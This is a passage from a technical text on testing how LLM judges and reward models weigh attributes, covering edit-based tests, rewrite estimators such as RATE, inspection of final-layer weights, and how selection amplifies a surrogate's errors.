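Some graders may need so many exceptions that a table of numbers stops helping. A written set of rules is another option. In *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025), Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues developed a two-stage method for producing one. They tested it on IBM's Granite Guardian and Meta's Llama Guard, two "guardrail" models that label text as harmful or harmless.

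The first stage, CLoVE, explains single decisions. A language model proposes concepts that favour each possible label. A standard tool called LIME then finds the words that most affected the guardrail's decision, and another language model discards any concept that those words don't support. In one example, a guardrail wrongly labelled a question about cutting the heads off fish as harmful. According to CLoVE's explanation, the guardrail chose that label because of the cutting and the distressing imagery, despite the culinary context and the genuine inquiry.

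The second stage, GloVE, merges many such explanations into a short policy. It groups similar concepts, uses a language model to propose candidate labels for each group, and keeps the label that follows from the most concepts in the group. A typical final rule is "harmful if violent terminology, despite sports context". This rule applies only when the text contains both the main concept and at least one of the opposing ones, so it describes a combination of attributes, which a weighted sum cannot do.

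The researchers measured fidelity as the share of texts on which the rules and the guardrail gave the same label. They compared GloVE with GELPE, an earlier method that builds a decision tree from individual words.

| Dataset | Granite Guardian: GloVE | Granite Guardian: GELPE | Llama Guard: GloVE | Llama Guard: GELPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| BeaverTails | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
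| HarmBench | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| OpenAIMod | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 0.68 |
| SafeRLHF | 0.84 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 0.95 | 0.22 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| XSTest | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.63 |

GloVE averages 0.85 for Granite Guardian, compared with GELPE's 0.52. For Llama Guard, GloVE averages 0.78 and GELPE 0.80, but GELPE's lead is partly misleading. On XSTest, GELPE agreed with Llama Guard 63 per cent of the time but had an F1 score of only 0.08, while GloVE's was 0.66. F1 combines how many of the texts in a class a method finds with how often it is right when it claims to have found one, so GELPE almost never identified the texts in that class.

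GloVE's highest figures need the same caution. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a single rule that labels everything harmful would also agree with a competent guardrail nearly every time. On the datasets that mix harmful and harmless texts, GloVE's fidelity is between 0.57 and 0.84. The paper doesn't compare GloVE with always guessing the more common label, or with a weighted sum of the same concepts, so we don't know whether the rules capture anything a sum would miss.

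The rules also seem to vary from one run of the method to another. For Granite Guardian on OpenAIMod, fidelity was 0.83 in the main results and 0.74 in a later experiment with the same method. When that experiment removed the check on the merged labels, fidelity fell from 0.99 to zero on SimpleSafetyTests but rose from 0.93 to 1.00 on HarmBench, although the paper describes a fall on every dataset for this guardrail.

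Gajcin and colleagues acknowledge that participants in their user study struggled to understand the rules. Eighteen volunteers from the researchers' own organisation saw either GloVE's or GELPE's explanation and then predicted a guardrail's decisions on ten prompts. They were right 60 per cent of the time with GloVE and 58 per cent with GELPE. The difference was not significant, though the GloVE group rated its explanation as more useful. A small table of weights might have done no better, but analysts should test any summary on readers before assuming that words are clearer than numbers.

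Asking a grader for its reasons does not replace these tests. Wang and colleagues compared critiques written by judges with critiques written by people. They report that 20 to 30 per cent of correct choices came with a flawed critique, rising to 33.6 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In one of their examples, a judge correctly preferred an answer about the French Revolution but praised its structure and called both answers accurate, whereas the human critic had rejected the other answer for historical errors. A critique that differs from a person's could still accurately explain the judge's choice. But an analyst who wants to turn a grader's stated reasons into rules should first check how well those rules predict its choices on new responses, just as for a table of weights.

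## Checking the weights by editing responses

An analyst can test the effect claim, that each weight gives the effect of changing its attribute, by editing a real response and having the grader score it again. If the weight on clarity is 0.2 per point and an edit raises clarity by two points, the score should rise by 0.4. This can reveal errors that testing on held-out responses can't. In an earlier example, noisy correctness ratings gave length a false weight of 0.24, but padding a response without changing its correctness would not change that grader's score.

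### Running the test

The analyst starts by sampling responses like those the grader will score in use. Some should have little of the attribute and some a lot, so that the analyst can edit in both directions. If the changes in score have a standard deviation of 1 point, 100 edited responses are enough to estimate the average change to within about 0.2 points.

Each kind of edit needs a written specification. *VoirDire* (2026), a paper on combining LLM judges' verdicts, specifies the attribute and passage to change, the rule for changing them, and the conditions the original and edited versions must meet, such as limits on length and word overlap. Its prompt for shortening a Yelp review allows the rewriting model to remove only redundancy and filler. Where possible, a program should make the edit, because code that removes bold formatting or swaps a name leaves everything else unchanged.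 To test the weight on correctness, changing one figure in a calculation by hand works well.

The analyst then rates both versions on every attribute in the sum, without telling the rater which version is the edit. If the target didn't move, or something else did, the pair needs another attempt or has to be dropped, and the analyst should report how many pairs each attribute lost. When small side effects are unavoidable, the prediction can include them:

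predicted change = w₁Δx₁ + … + wₖΔxₖ,

where each Δx is the edited version's rating minus the original's. This tests several weights at once, so a mismatch doesn't show which one is wrong.

The grader should score both versions under the same conditions and the same number of times. The difference between two single scores has twice the noise variance of one score, so an LLM judge usually has to score each version several times. A grader that chooses between responses can compare the two versions in both orders. The predicted win rate for the edited version is then σ(predicted change).

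Pairwise weights are often too small for this comparison. In the earlier example, a length advantage added 1 to the log-odds, but leaving out correctness shrank the fitted weight to 0.2. The two versions of an edited response are equally correct, so the longer one would win 73 per cent of the time, while the fitted weight predicts 55 per cent. If every observed effect exceeds its weight by about the same factor, the ratios between the weights may still be right.

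The last step is to plot observed change against predicted change, with a different colour for each attribute. If the weights are accurate, each attribute's average falls on the diagonal. If an attribute has a sizeable predicted change but an average observed change near zero, its weight is wrong. The edits should vary in size, because edits that all raise clarity by one point all have the same predicted change. A few edits with a predicted change of zero, such as reordering clauses, show how much scores move for reasons that the summary leaves out.

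### Why a rewrite changes more than its target

When there are hundreds of responses to edit, a language model usually does the rewriting. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) defines the ideal edited answer as the one that would have resulted if one attribute had been set differently and every other influence on the answer had stayed the same. It calls such answers intractable to generate and approximates them with language models' rewrites, which it uses to train a reward model.

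Edits made by language models tend to go wrong in predictable ways. The models usually write clean text, so they correct spelling whatever the instruction was. Some attributes are also hard to change without changing others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lengthening a sentence about the benefits of exercise. The longer version recommends jogging or cycling for at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol levels, so it is also more specific and more technical.

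Editing a response's tone can also change its factual claims. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o reverse the sentiment of responses. GPT-4o changed a sentence listing potatoes, tomatoes and okra as popular choices to say they were unpopular. The reward fell from 0.109 to 0.090, but either the negative tone or the false statement could have caused the drop.

Telling the model to change nothing else doesn't reliably prevent side effects. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) needed to lengthen scientific sentences without adding to their claims. The model padded them with phrases such as "as is well known", which add new claims. For 67.4 per cent of the first 46 pairs, most annotators thought that one version claimed more than the evidence allowed. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve this, but a program that searched for a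 fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9 per cent.

Using a model to approve the edits can introduce a different bias. An early version of the same study accepted an edit only if a second model judged that it made the sentence claim more. That model rejected all 12 verified edits that made a claim more confident, describing each change in its notes as real but unimportant. A test set filtered this way keeps only the changes that a language model already detects, so it would make LLM judges look more sensitive than they are. People should check at least a sample of the edits, including the rejected ones.

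### RATE: comparing two rewrites

Reber and colleagues found a way to use imperfect rewrites to measure how an attribute that is either present or absent affects a reward model's score on average. In their method, Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimators (RATE), a language model rewrites each response to switch the attribute, then rewrites the result to switch it back. RATE compares the rewards of the two rewrites and ignores the original's reward.

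To see why this helps, let w be the target attribute, z everything that rewriting leaves alone, such as the topic, and u everything it may disturb, such as spelling. Suppose the reward is g(w, z) + h(u). For a response that starts without the attribute, the three versions have these rewards:

- original: g(0, z) + h(u)
- first rewrite: g(1, z) + h(u′)
- second rewrite: g(0, z) + h(u″)

Subtracting the original from the first rewrite gives the true effect, g(1, z) − g(0, z), plus an error of h(u′) − h(u). If rewriting fixes typos and the reward model dislikes typos, this error is positive. Subtracting the second rewrite from the first gives the same true effect plus h(u′) − h(u″). Both of these versions have been through the rewriter, so their spelling is equally clean and the error averages zero. The full estimator is

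average effect = (1/n) × [sum of (R₁ − R₂) over responses without the attribute + sum of (R₂ − R₁) over responses with it],

where R₁ and R₂ are the rewards of the first and second rewrites and n is the number of responses.

Reber and colleagues tested this on an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. The reward for one of these reviews rose from −7.6 to −5.6 when GPT-4o changed the opening and fixed the typos, and it didn't change when GPT-4o restored the opening vowel. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes it appear that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites gives the correct answer of zero. Across the dataset, the single-rewrite estimate became more biased as typos became more frequent, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gave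 estimates near zero.

The cancellation depends on two assumptions. The first is that the rewriter's side effects follow the same pattern in both directions. The vegetable example breaks this assumption because the negative version is false and the positive one isn't, so RATE would count the reward lost to the falsehood as an effect of sentiment. The second is that the side effects add to the reward separately, without interacting with the target attribute or anything else in the response. Using RATE to test an additive summary therefore requires assuming some additivity. Reber and colleagues present these assumptions as sufficient for the method to work, but don't claim that they always hold.

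They also compared RATE with the naive method, which takes the average reward of responses with an attribute and subtracts the average reward of responses without it. Across several leading reward models of the time, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest that the well-known "length bias" of reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation.

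Eight randomly chosen answers in the paper show how much the second rewrite can matter. They come from ELI5, a collection of simple explanations, and a reward model called ArmoRM scored them. When we compare each original with its first rewrite, the longer version scores higher all eight times, by an average of 0.0188. When we compare the two rewrites, the longer version scores higher five times, by an average of 0.0020. Eight answers are too few to establish either figure. RATE may also overcorrect when the original was already long. Shortening it can remove details that lengthening doesn't bring back, so RATE would measure the value of the padding added in the second rewrite instead of the lost details.

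To check a weight with RATE, the analyst also needs to know how large a change the rewriter makes. If the weight is 0.1 per hundred words and the two rewrites differ by 150 words on average, the predicted effect is 0.15. Both rounds of rewriting cost about $60 for 25,000 film reviews.

### What later work added

RATE shows which attributes a reward model rewards, but not whether people prefer them too. Bharadwaj and colleagues used the method on four reward models and three LLM judges, and had three people vote on each of 100 edited pairs per attribute. The models' choices conflicted with the majority vote in 39.4 per cent of comparisons. The LLM judges chose the more sycophantic version roughly 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Reward models strongly preferred lists, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15 per cent of those pairs.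 These results count how often each version won, so they can be used to check the sign of a weight but not its size.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu et al., 2026) explains a reward model's preferences with short descriptions of behaviours it favours, such as breaking a process into ordered steps, and checks each description by editing both responses in a pair. One edit adds the behaviour to the lower-scoring response, which should raise its reward. The other removes it from the higher-scoring response, which should lower its reward. Before each edit, a language model quotes the passages where the behaviour appears, to guide the rewriter. Requiring both results gives some protection against a rewriter that improves every response it edits, because general improvements would counteract the drop in reward expected from the second edit.

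Their results show how far apart prediction and effect can be. For a reward model called FsfairX, explanations from GPT-4o correctly predicted 74.6 per cent of preferences, but only 35.6 per cent of the explanations passed both edits. A small model that He and colleagues trained on the results of such edits reached 91.6 and 48.4 per cent. Some of the failures were probably bad rewrites of good explanations, so the pass rates may be too low. But an analyst who saw only the 91.6 per cent would have far too much confidence in the explanations. (Analysts can use the same kind of edit to test a grader's own account of its reasons.)

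### Edits that should and shouldn't change a verdict

Studies of bias in LLM judges mostly use edits that shouldn't change the verdict. In August 2026, Chen and colleagues tested judges with both these edits and edits that should change the verdict. The judges assessed whether a scientific sentence claimed more than its evidence supported. Some edits widened the claim, for example from "in this basin" to "in all basins", while others made it more confident, as in changing "may improve" to "substantially and consistently improves". The control edits changed only the formatting, register or order of clauses.

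Separate families of models wrote the edits, checked them and acted as judges. Three people decided whether each edit had changed what the sentence claimed. On average, any two of them agreed on 85.2 per cent of the 478 pairs. The final test used 246 edits that should change the verdict and 96 that shouldn't.

The study measures invariance, S, the share of control edits that leave the verdict unchanged, and sensitivity, R, the share of meaningful edits that change it. Neither is informative alone, because a judge that always gives the same verdict has a perfect S of 1 but an R of 0. A judge can also raise one measure while lowering the other by using a stricter or looser cut-off, so the researchers collected grades and set each judge's cut-off themselves, keeping S at 0.90 or higher.

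At those cut-offs, the seven judges had an average S of 0.945 and an average R of 0.319. They missed about two-thirds of the changes that people had confirmed. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout had the lowest, at 0.093. All seven judges noticed widened claims more often than more confident ones, with averages of 38.3 and 26.2 per cent. (The abstract also mentions a result about prompting for accuracy, but the paper lists that experiment as not measured.)

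These were all fairly small models doing one task, so larger judges may do better. Coarse grading could explain some of the misses, since a small change may affect a judge's assessment without moving its grade past the cut-off if it uses only a few distinct grades. On the other hand, some of Claude Haiku 4.5's changed verdicts could be noise, since it repeated its own grade only 41 per cent of the time. However, this noise changed its verdict on only about 8 per cent of the control edits.

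Chen and colleagues also looked at why comparisons with labelled data hadn't revealed this weakness. They trained simple classifiers to pick the preferred response in each pair from surface features, such as length, punctuation and short sequences of characters. On four public datasets, the classifiers matched 55 to 67 per cent of the labels, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. (The paper gives this range for five datasets, but one contains ratings instead of pairs.) They did best on the human votes in MT-Bench, matching 67.4 per cent. In RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, always picking the shorter response is right 59.7 per cent of the time.

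A judge can agree with labels more often than chance even if its scores depend only on surface features, so agreement with labels can't replace an edit test. An edit test of a weighted sum needs edits to substance as well as to surface features. For example, if the sum gives formatting zero weight and overclaiming a large weight, formatting edits could all leave the judge's score unchanged, as predicted, and the weight for overclaiming could still be wrong.

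### Average effects and individual effects

Suppose a grader adds 2 points for extra detail on half of the prompts and deducts 1 point on the other half. The average effect is 0.5, so a weight of 0.5 passes a test that compares only average effects. But no single edit changes the score by 0.5. The weight's root-mean-square error on individual edits is 1.5 points, compared with 1.58 for predicting no change. The weight is therefore accurate for the average of many edits but nearly useless to a writer deciding whether to add detail to one answer.

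The analyst should therefore report the spread of the observed changes as well as their mean. If a single score has noise variance σ² and each version gets K scores, noise adds 2σ²/K to the variance of the changes. With σ² = 0.25 and K = 5, noise adds 0.10. If the observed changes have a variance of 0.50, the other 0.40 comes from real differences in the effect or from errors in the rewrites.

RATE's rewriting errors cancel only on average, so they still affect individual results. In ten examples of sentiment edits that Reber and colleagues print, the positive rewrite's advantage ranges from −0.003 to 0.070. The largest comes from an answer about a criminal justice degree, where the rewriter changed what the degree is "able to" do to "unable to". An analyst can separate such errors from real differences by having the model rewrite each response several times and checking whether the effect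 stays the same. If real differences remain, the next step is to compare the effects across types of prompt.

### Combinations that never occur

Editing can also produce responses unlike those the grader normally receives. When Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, they got a question about whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They read the rewrites to look for such cases and avoided datasets where the edited attribute often didn't apply.

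Other edited responses read well but combine attributes that never occur together. The table gives a made-up grader's scores for responses in two tones, with and without evidence.

| Response | Grader's score | Sum's prediction | Occurs naturally? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged, no evidence | 4 | 4 | Yes |
| Hedged, with evidence | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Confident, with evidence | 6 | 6 | Yes |
| Confident, no evidence | 2 | 5 | No |

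A weighted sum with a constant of 4 and weights of 1 for evidence and 1 for confidence fits the score of every natural response exactly, so testing it on natural responses can't reveal an error. Removing the evidence lowers the score of a hedged response by 1, as the weighted sum predicts, but lowers the score of a confident response by 4.

Whether this counts against the summary depends on its purpose. The summary can still predict the scores of natural responses, but training a model against the grader might produce confident answers without evidence, and the developer would need to know that the grader gives such answers a 2. The analyst should check whether each edited response's combination of ratings also occurs in natural responses, and report results for new combinations separately.

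The average effect here also depends on the direction of the edits. Adding evidence to natural responses that lack it raises the score by 1. If the three natural kinds are equally common, removing evidence from the responses that have it lowers the score by 2.5 on average. A single average over all the responses would be 2, which matches neither figure. Reber and colleagues therefore estimated the two averages separately, and found that they can differ substantially in real reward models.

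### Internal computation

A summary could pass all of these tests even if the grader computes its scores differently. For example, Hoffman's two equivalent formulas would give the same change in score after every edit. A grader might also compute one overall score without estimating correctness or clarity separately, and each edit might happen to shift that score by the listed weight.

An edit can also change more than the feature it is meant to test. If correcting an answer usually means inserting a specific figure, the score may rise because the grader rewards specific figures, whether or not they are right. The analyst can check this by inserting wrong figures, or by making corrections that add no figures.

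## Weighted sums inside and outside reward models

Only a grader's internals can provide evidence for the computation claim, that the grader estimates each attribute and adds up the estimates. Reward models are well suited to this study because developers have published many of them in full and the last step of a typical one is a weighted sum.

### The final layer

A reward model converts a prompt and response into a list of numbers, h, known as the hidden state. Its last layer then computes

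r = w·h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b.

The open reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 has a hidden state with 4,096 entries. A weighted sum of these entries gives the exact reward for every response, but the entries have no names.

Naming the entries of h wouldn't be enough, because the layers that produce h aren't linear and an entry can already contain a threshold or a veto. Suppose a made-up model has three entries: h₁ is 1 if the response is correct and 0 otherwise, h₂ is 1 if it is safe and 0 otherwise, and h₃ is h₁ × h₂. If the final weights are 0, 0 and 1, the reward is a weighted sum of the entries, but it is also a veto rule, since an incorrect or unsafe response gets 0. An analyst could read correctness and safety perfectly from this hidden state and still be wrong to conclude that the model adds them up.

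The final layer amounts to a weighted sum of attributes only if each attribute is itself a fixed weighted sum of the hidden state's entries, aⱼ = uⱼ·h, and the final weights are a combination of those same directions, w = c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ. Then r = c₁a₁ + … + cₖaₖ + b, where cⱼ is the weight on attribute aⱼ. If part of w lies outside the span of those directions, the reward also depends on something other than the listed attributes. This can easily happen with ten attributes and 4,096 entries, because the attributes' directions span at most ten of the 4,096 dimensions.

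In *reward-lens*, a paper introducing a software library for studying reward models, Nadaf (2026) estimated directions for six concepts from pairs of contrasting texts and compared them with w. In the Skywork model, the cosines ranged from 0.245 to 0.340, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The cosine was 0.261 for confidence and 0.245 for hedging. It's odd that both would raise the reward, since they are near-opposites, and the two directions probably share something that neither name describes. In a test with only two pairs of texts that differed in confidence, the same model scored the confident version lower.

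Nadaf also added each direction to the model's internal state in varying amounts, and the Skywork reward rose almost linearly. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because adding an amount α of a direction v to the final hidden state must change the reward by α(w·v), whatever the earlier layers do. The slopes were all between 2.8 and 2.95 times the cosines, which is roughly what the final layer would produce by itself.

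### Dividing the reward among components

The reward can also be split by where in the network it comes from. Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between words, and an MLP, which processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running total that becomes h. Multiplying each output by w therefore divides the reward into contributions, 64 from a 32-layer model plus one from the initial word embeddings. (The model rescales the total before the last layer, so the split is exact only if the analyst treats that scaling as fixed.)

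By this measure, which Nadaf calls component attribution, the reward comes mostly from the end of the network. For each of helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs.

To test whether components' contributions match their effects, Nadaf took one pair of responses from each of those three categories. One component at a time, he replaced its output on the better response with its output on the worse one and measured how much the reward changed. In the Skywork model, the rank correlations between contribution and effect were −0.445 for helpfulness, −0.255 for correctness and −0.067 for safety. For helpfulness, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), but replacing the first MLP's output had the largest effect, at 30.31.

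Even in an exact sum, a component's contribution can differ from the effect of removing it, because later components read the output of earlier ones. Suppose component A adds 1 to the reward, and component B reads A's output and adds 4. Removing A also removes B's input, so the reward falls by 5 rather than 1.

An effect of 30.31 is nearly five times the average gap of 6.4 between the two responses in a helpfulness pair, so the replacement probably created an internal state that neither response would produce. Nadaf reports that late MLPs had almost no effect and attributes this to redundancy, in which parallel paths make up for the loss. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last MLP, because only the rescaling comes between it and the reward. That MLP may have contributed about the same to both responses, or the replacement may not have lined up their final words. The study gives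 good reason not to treat contributions as effects, but with one pair per category, it doesn't establish how much the two usually differ.

### Editing the final weights

Changing a reward model's final weights can be useful, even though the individual weights have no readable meaning. In *BIASREDUCER*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) edited only these weights, w, to reduce each model's dependence on length, verbosity, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji.

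They first trained a detector, z, for each attribute, using measured differences between responses (such as word counts) and rewrites that added or removed the attribute. They then calculated C, the covariance of the hidden state with the detector. Because the reward is linear in h, its own covariance with the detector is simply w·C. The edit is

w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C,

which leaves a covariance of (1 − λ)(w·C). With λ = 1, the edited reward is uncorrelated with the detector on the data used to calculate C. For each attribute, the researchers chose the λ that changed rewards most without lowering accuracy on held-out preference pairs by more than a set amount. For a new dataset, their method picks which corrections to apply from the responses and rewards alone, without the preference labels.

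The table gives average accuracy over five reward models on benchmarks designed to expose superficial preferences.

| Benchmark | Original | Further training | One correction | Several corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench-Hard | 52.5% | 56.7% | 58.7% | 60.8% |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 48.5% | 50.8% |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.0% | 73.9% |

Several corrections together added 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points, more than the better of two methods that trained the model further. The 18-point gain only brought the models from well below chance to about chance.

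The best correction differed between datasets. Applying the original data's best correction to every dataset gained 6.6, 10.1 and 1.0 points, while choosing one for each dataset gained 6.2, 15.7 and 6.0. A model's w is the same on every dataset, so the difference must come from the responses. Which attributes vary, and which rise together, depends on the dataset. Even with full access to the final weights, an analyst therefore can't name the most important attribute without specifying the set of responses.

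The gains also don't measure the effect of length or confidence alone. The detectors' average correlation with the attributes they were meant to detect was only 0.55. C includes everything that tends to rise with the attribute, so the edit can also remove some of the reward for real quality. When Liu and colleagues instead edited along the direction their network used to represent each attribute, the gains fell to only about half a point on each benchmark.

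### ArmoRM, a reward built from attribute scores

Some developers avoid the naming problem by building the reward out of attribute scores. The best-known example is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They fitted 19 "heads" to the hidden state of an existing reward model based on Llama-3 8B. Each head uses a weighted sum of the hidden state's values to predict one kind of rating, such as correctness, verbosity or code readability.

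A second, smaller network reads only the prompt and produces 19 "gating" weights, which are never negative and add up to 1. The developers wanted safety to count heavily for a prompt that might lead to a harmful answer, and helpfulness to count more for a maths problem. They trained the gating network on preference pairs with the usual Bradley-Terry loss while keeping the heads fixed.

Most heads gave higher scores to wordier responses, and positive gating weights would have carried that tendency into the reward. The developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head from every head. The full formula is

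R = g₁(x)(r₁ − λ₁v) + … + g₁₉(x)(r₁₉ − λ₁₉v),

where x is the prompt, rᵢ is the output of head i, v is the output of the verbosity head, and gᵢ is a gating weight. They set each λᵢ so that the corrected head had no rank correlation with the verbosity head on UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated responses.

By construction, the reward equals the weighted sum of the head outputs, and the example code that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) published with the model checks this to within 0.001. The weights vary between prompts but are the same for all responses to a given prompt. If one head's output rose by 0.1 and the others stayed the same, the reward would change by exactly 0.1 times that head's final coefficient. The prediction, effect and computation claims therefore all hold for the head outputs, using each prompt's own weights.

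None of this guarantees that a head measures what its label describes. The published example asks for synonyms of "beautiful", and its three largest coefficients are 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for following instructions. There is no code in the question or the answer. The code-complexity head learned from ratings of programming answers, so nobody knows what it measures in a list of adjectives. The gating network's training rewarded it for picking the preferred response, and any head that helped would do, whatever its name. (The negative coefficient comes from the length correction, since gating weights can't be negative.)

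Other heads have labels that are accurate but not very informative. Four of the 19 predict overall scores, so a large weight on one of them leaves open what that overall score depends on. There are also two helpfulness heads, one trained on human ratings and the other on GPT-4 ratings. The developers reasonably kept both because the raters had followed different rubrics. But if the two outputs are nearly identical, we can learn little about priorities from how the weight is split between them.

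The length correction can mislead too. Suppose a head measures correctness perfectly, but its output correlates at 0.6 with verbosity in the reference data because longer answers there are more often right. If both have a variance of 1, removing the ordinary correlation means subtracting 0.6 times verbosity. The corrected head then penalises padding, which didn't affect the original score. On other data, where longer answers aren't more correct, its correlation with verbosity would be negative. A correction can also raise the correlation between reward and length. A probe-based method in *One Bias After Another* (2026) changed rewards by under 10 per cent for short responses and by up to 20 per cent for long ones, and in one model that correlation rose from 0.369 to 0.441.

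ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the reward model it started from. The gating network had learned from ten preference datasets, so the improvement could come from the extra data and isn't evidence that the labels are right. Nadaf's replacement test gave an average correlation of −0.027 for ArmoRM. By default, his library uses the plain average of this model's 19 head directions, without the gating, so that figure may not describe the reward ArmoRM actually gives.

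### Attribute heads next to a preference head

Ratings of individual attributes are scarcer than simple preferences, and models trained only on such ratings are often less accurate at picking the better response. In *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one head on preference pairs and the others on attribute ratings, all on a shared network, minimising the sum of the two errors.

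Both the attribute heads and the preference head improved. With a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and 40,000 preference pairs, the average of the attribute heads scored 79.9 on RewardBench, up from 66.0 for attribute heads trained alone. With a smaller Gemma model, the preference head scored 71.0, up from 64.2.

This helps people who need an accurate reward model more than people who want an interpretable one. The SMORM-F variant scores responses with only the preference head, so its reward isn't a sum of the attribute scores. The attribute ratings affect the reward only through their influence on the hidden state during training. The benchmarks also test whether the average of the attribute heads picks the preferred response. That average could improve simply because the heads moved closer to an overall judgement of the response, like the halo effect in human raters. Checking whether each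 head measures its named attribute would require comparing its scores with new ratings of that attribute.

Zhang and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that the average attribute score is at least c × (preference score) − ε, where c and ε are constants. They infer that the preference head can guide the attribute heads. But a higher preference score only raises the lower bound on the average. If two responses have lower bounds of 2 and 3, their averages could still be 5 and 4. A response could also do badly on any one attribute, since the bound applies only to the average.

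### Why selection is harder than prediction

So far the weights have described rewards for a given set of responses. Keeping the best of n drafts, or training a model towards higher rewards, favours responses at or beyond the edge of the data used to fit the weights.

Suppose a reward rises by 1 point per 100 words up to 300 words and then stays flat. In a dataset where nearly all responses are shorter than 300 words, a weight of 1 point per 100 words predicts the reward very well. But if someone uses this weighted sum to select among responses and one is 600 words long, the sum predicts 6 points from length, while the reward model gives 3.

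Real reward models seem to have curves like this. In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's scores from response length alone. The fitted curve rose steeply and almost linearly for short responses, flattened for longer ones, and in some cases turned slightly downwards. The curve comes from natural responses, so part of it may reflect their quality. Its height can't be read in reward points, because the network was trained only to maximise the correlation between its predictions and the scores, which doesn't change when the curve is stretched. But the shape is a good reason to distrust a single length weight outside the range where it was fitted.

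Training can magnify rare errors much more than ordinary testing suggests. A common form of training limits how far a model may move from its starting point, and the ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to

(original probability) × e^(r/β),

where r is the reward and a smaller β means harder optimisation. Suppose a surrogate stands in for the reward and gives every response to a prompt the same, correct score, except for one response in 1,000 that it overrates by 5 points. Its mean squared error is only 0.025. With β = 1, the overrated responses go from 0.1 per cent of the output to about 13 per cent, and with β = 0.5 they make up about 96 per cent.

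Higuchi, Kawata and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem in *How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization*, using a simplified setting where inputs are random points and the reward depends on one hidden direction. They point out that a small prediction error on the original data doesn't guarantee a good result after optimisation, because the exponential can enlarge mild errors where rewards are high. Their bounds also get worse when the fitting weights examples using an imperfect stand-in for the reward. The setting is far from a real language model, but developers' training methods target the same exponential formula.

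### Testing a surrogate with best-of-n selection

Best-of-n selection is a cheap way to see whether a weighted sum survives some optimisation. The analyst can run the test as follows:

1. Sample 256 responses to each of at least 100 new prompts, from the model whose outputs the grader will score in use.
2. Score every response with the reward model, rate its attributes, and calculate the weighted sum without refitting the weights.
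3. For n = 4, 16, 64 and 256, divide each prompt's responses into random groups of n. In each group, find the response with the highest reward and the one with the highest weighted sum.
4. Record how often the two choices match, and how much reward is lost by taking the sum's choice.
5. Record the sum's average error on both choices, keeping the sign, as well as the spread of the errors.
6. Read the choices with the largest errors and compare their attribute ratings with the range in the fitting data.

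With ten attributes, this takes 256,000 ratings, so it helps if a program can measure some of the attributes. If the grader is an LLM judge, the analyst should score the chosen responses again before calculating errors, because the highest of 256 noisy scores is usually inflated by chance.

Some of the error will grow with n even if nothing is wrong. Suppose that within each prompt, the rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the weighted sum has an R-squared of 0.80 with errors unrelated to its predictions. The table gives the expected results.

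| n | Reward of the reward model's choice | Reward lost by taking the sum's choice | Sum's underestimate of the reward model's choice | Sum's average error on its own choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0 |
| 256 | 2.83 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0 |

The sum underestimates the responses that the reward model scores highest, because a response with a very high reward usually gets some of that reward from something the sum leaves out. The sum and the reward model also pick the same response less often as n grows. Neither result shows that the weights have failed unless the numbers are clearly worse than those in the table. The last column is more useful as a warning, because if the sum increasingly overestimates the responses it scores highest, it has probably missed a curved relationship, a veto or a combination of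 attributes that was rare in the fitting data.

The R-squared in this calculation has to come from comparing responses to the same prompt, since selection never compares responses to different prompts.

### What happens to errors under selection and training

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) came closest to this test in *Compositional preference models for aligning LMs*. They had a language model rate responses on 13 attributes, such as factuality, readability and bias. They then added length as another feature and used logistic regression to fit a weighted sum to preferences. In one experiment, the preferences came from an existing reward model, treated as the "gold" standard, so the weighted sum was a surrogate for that model.

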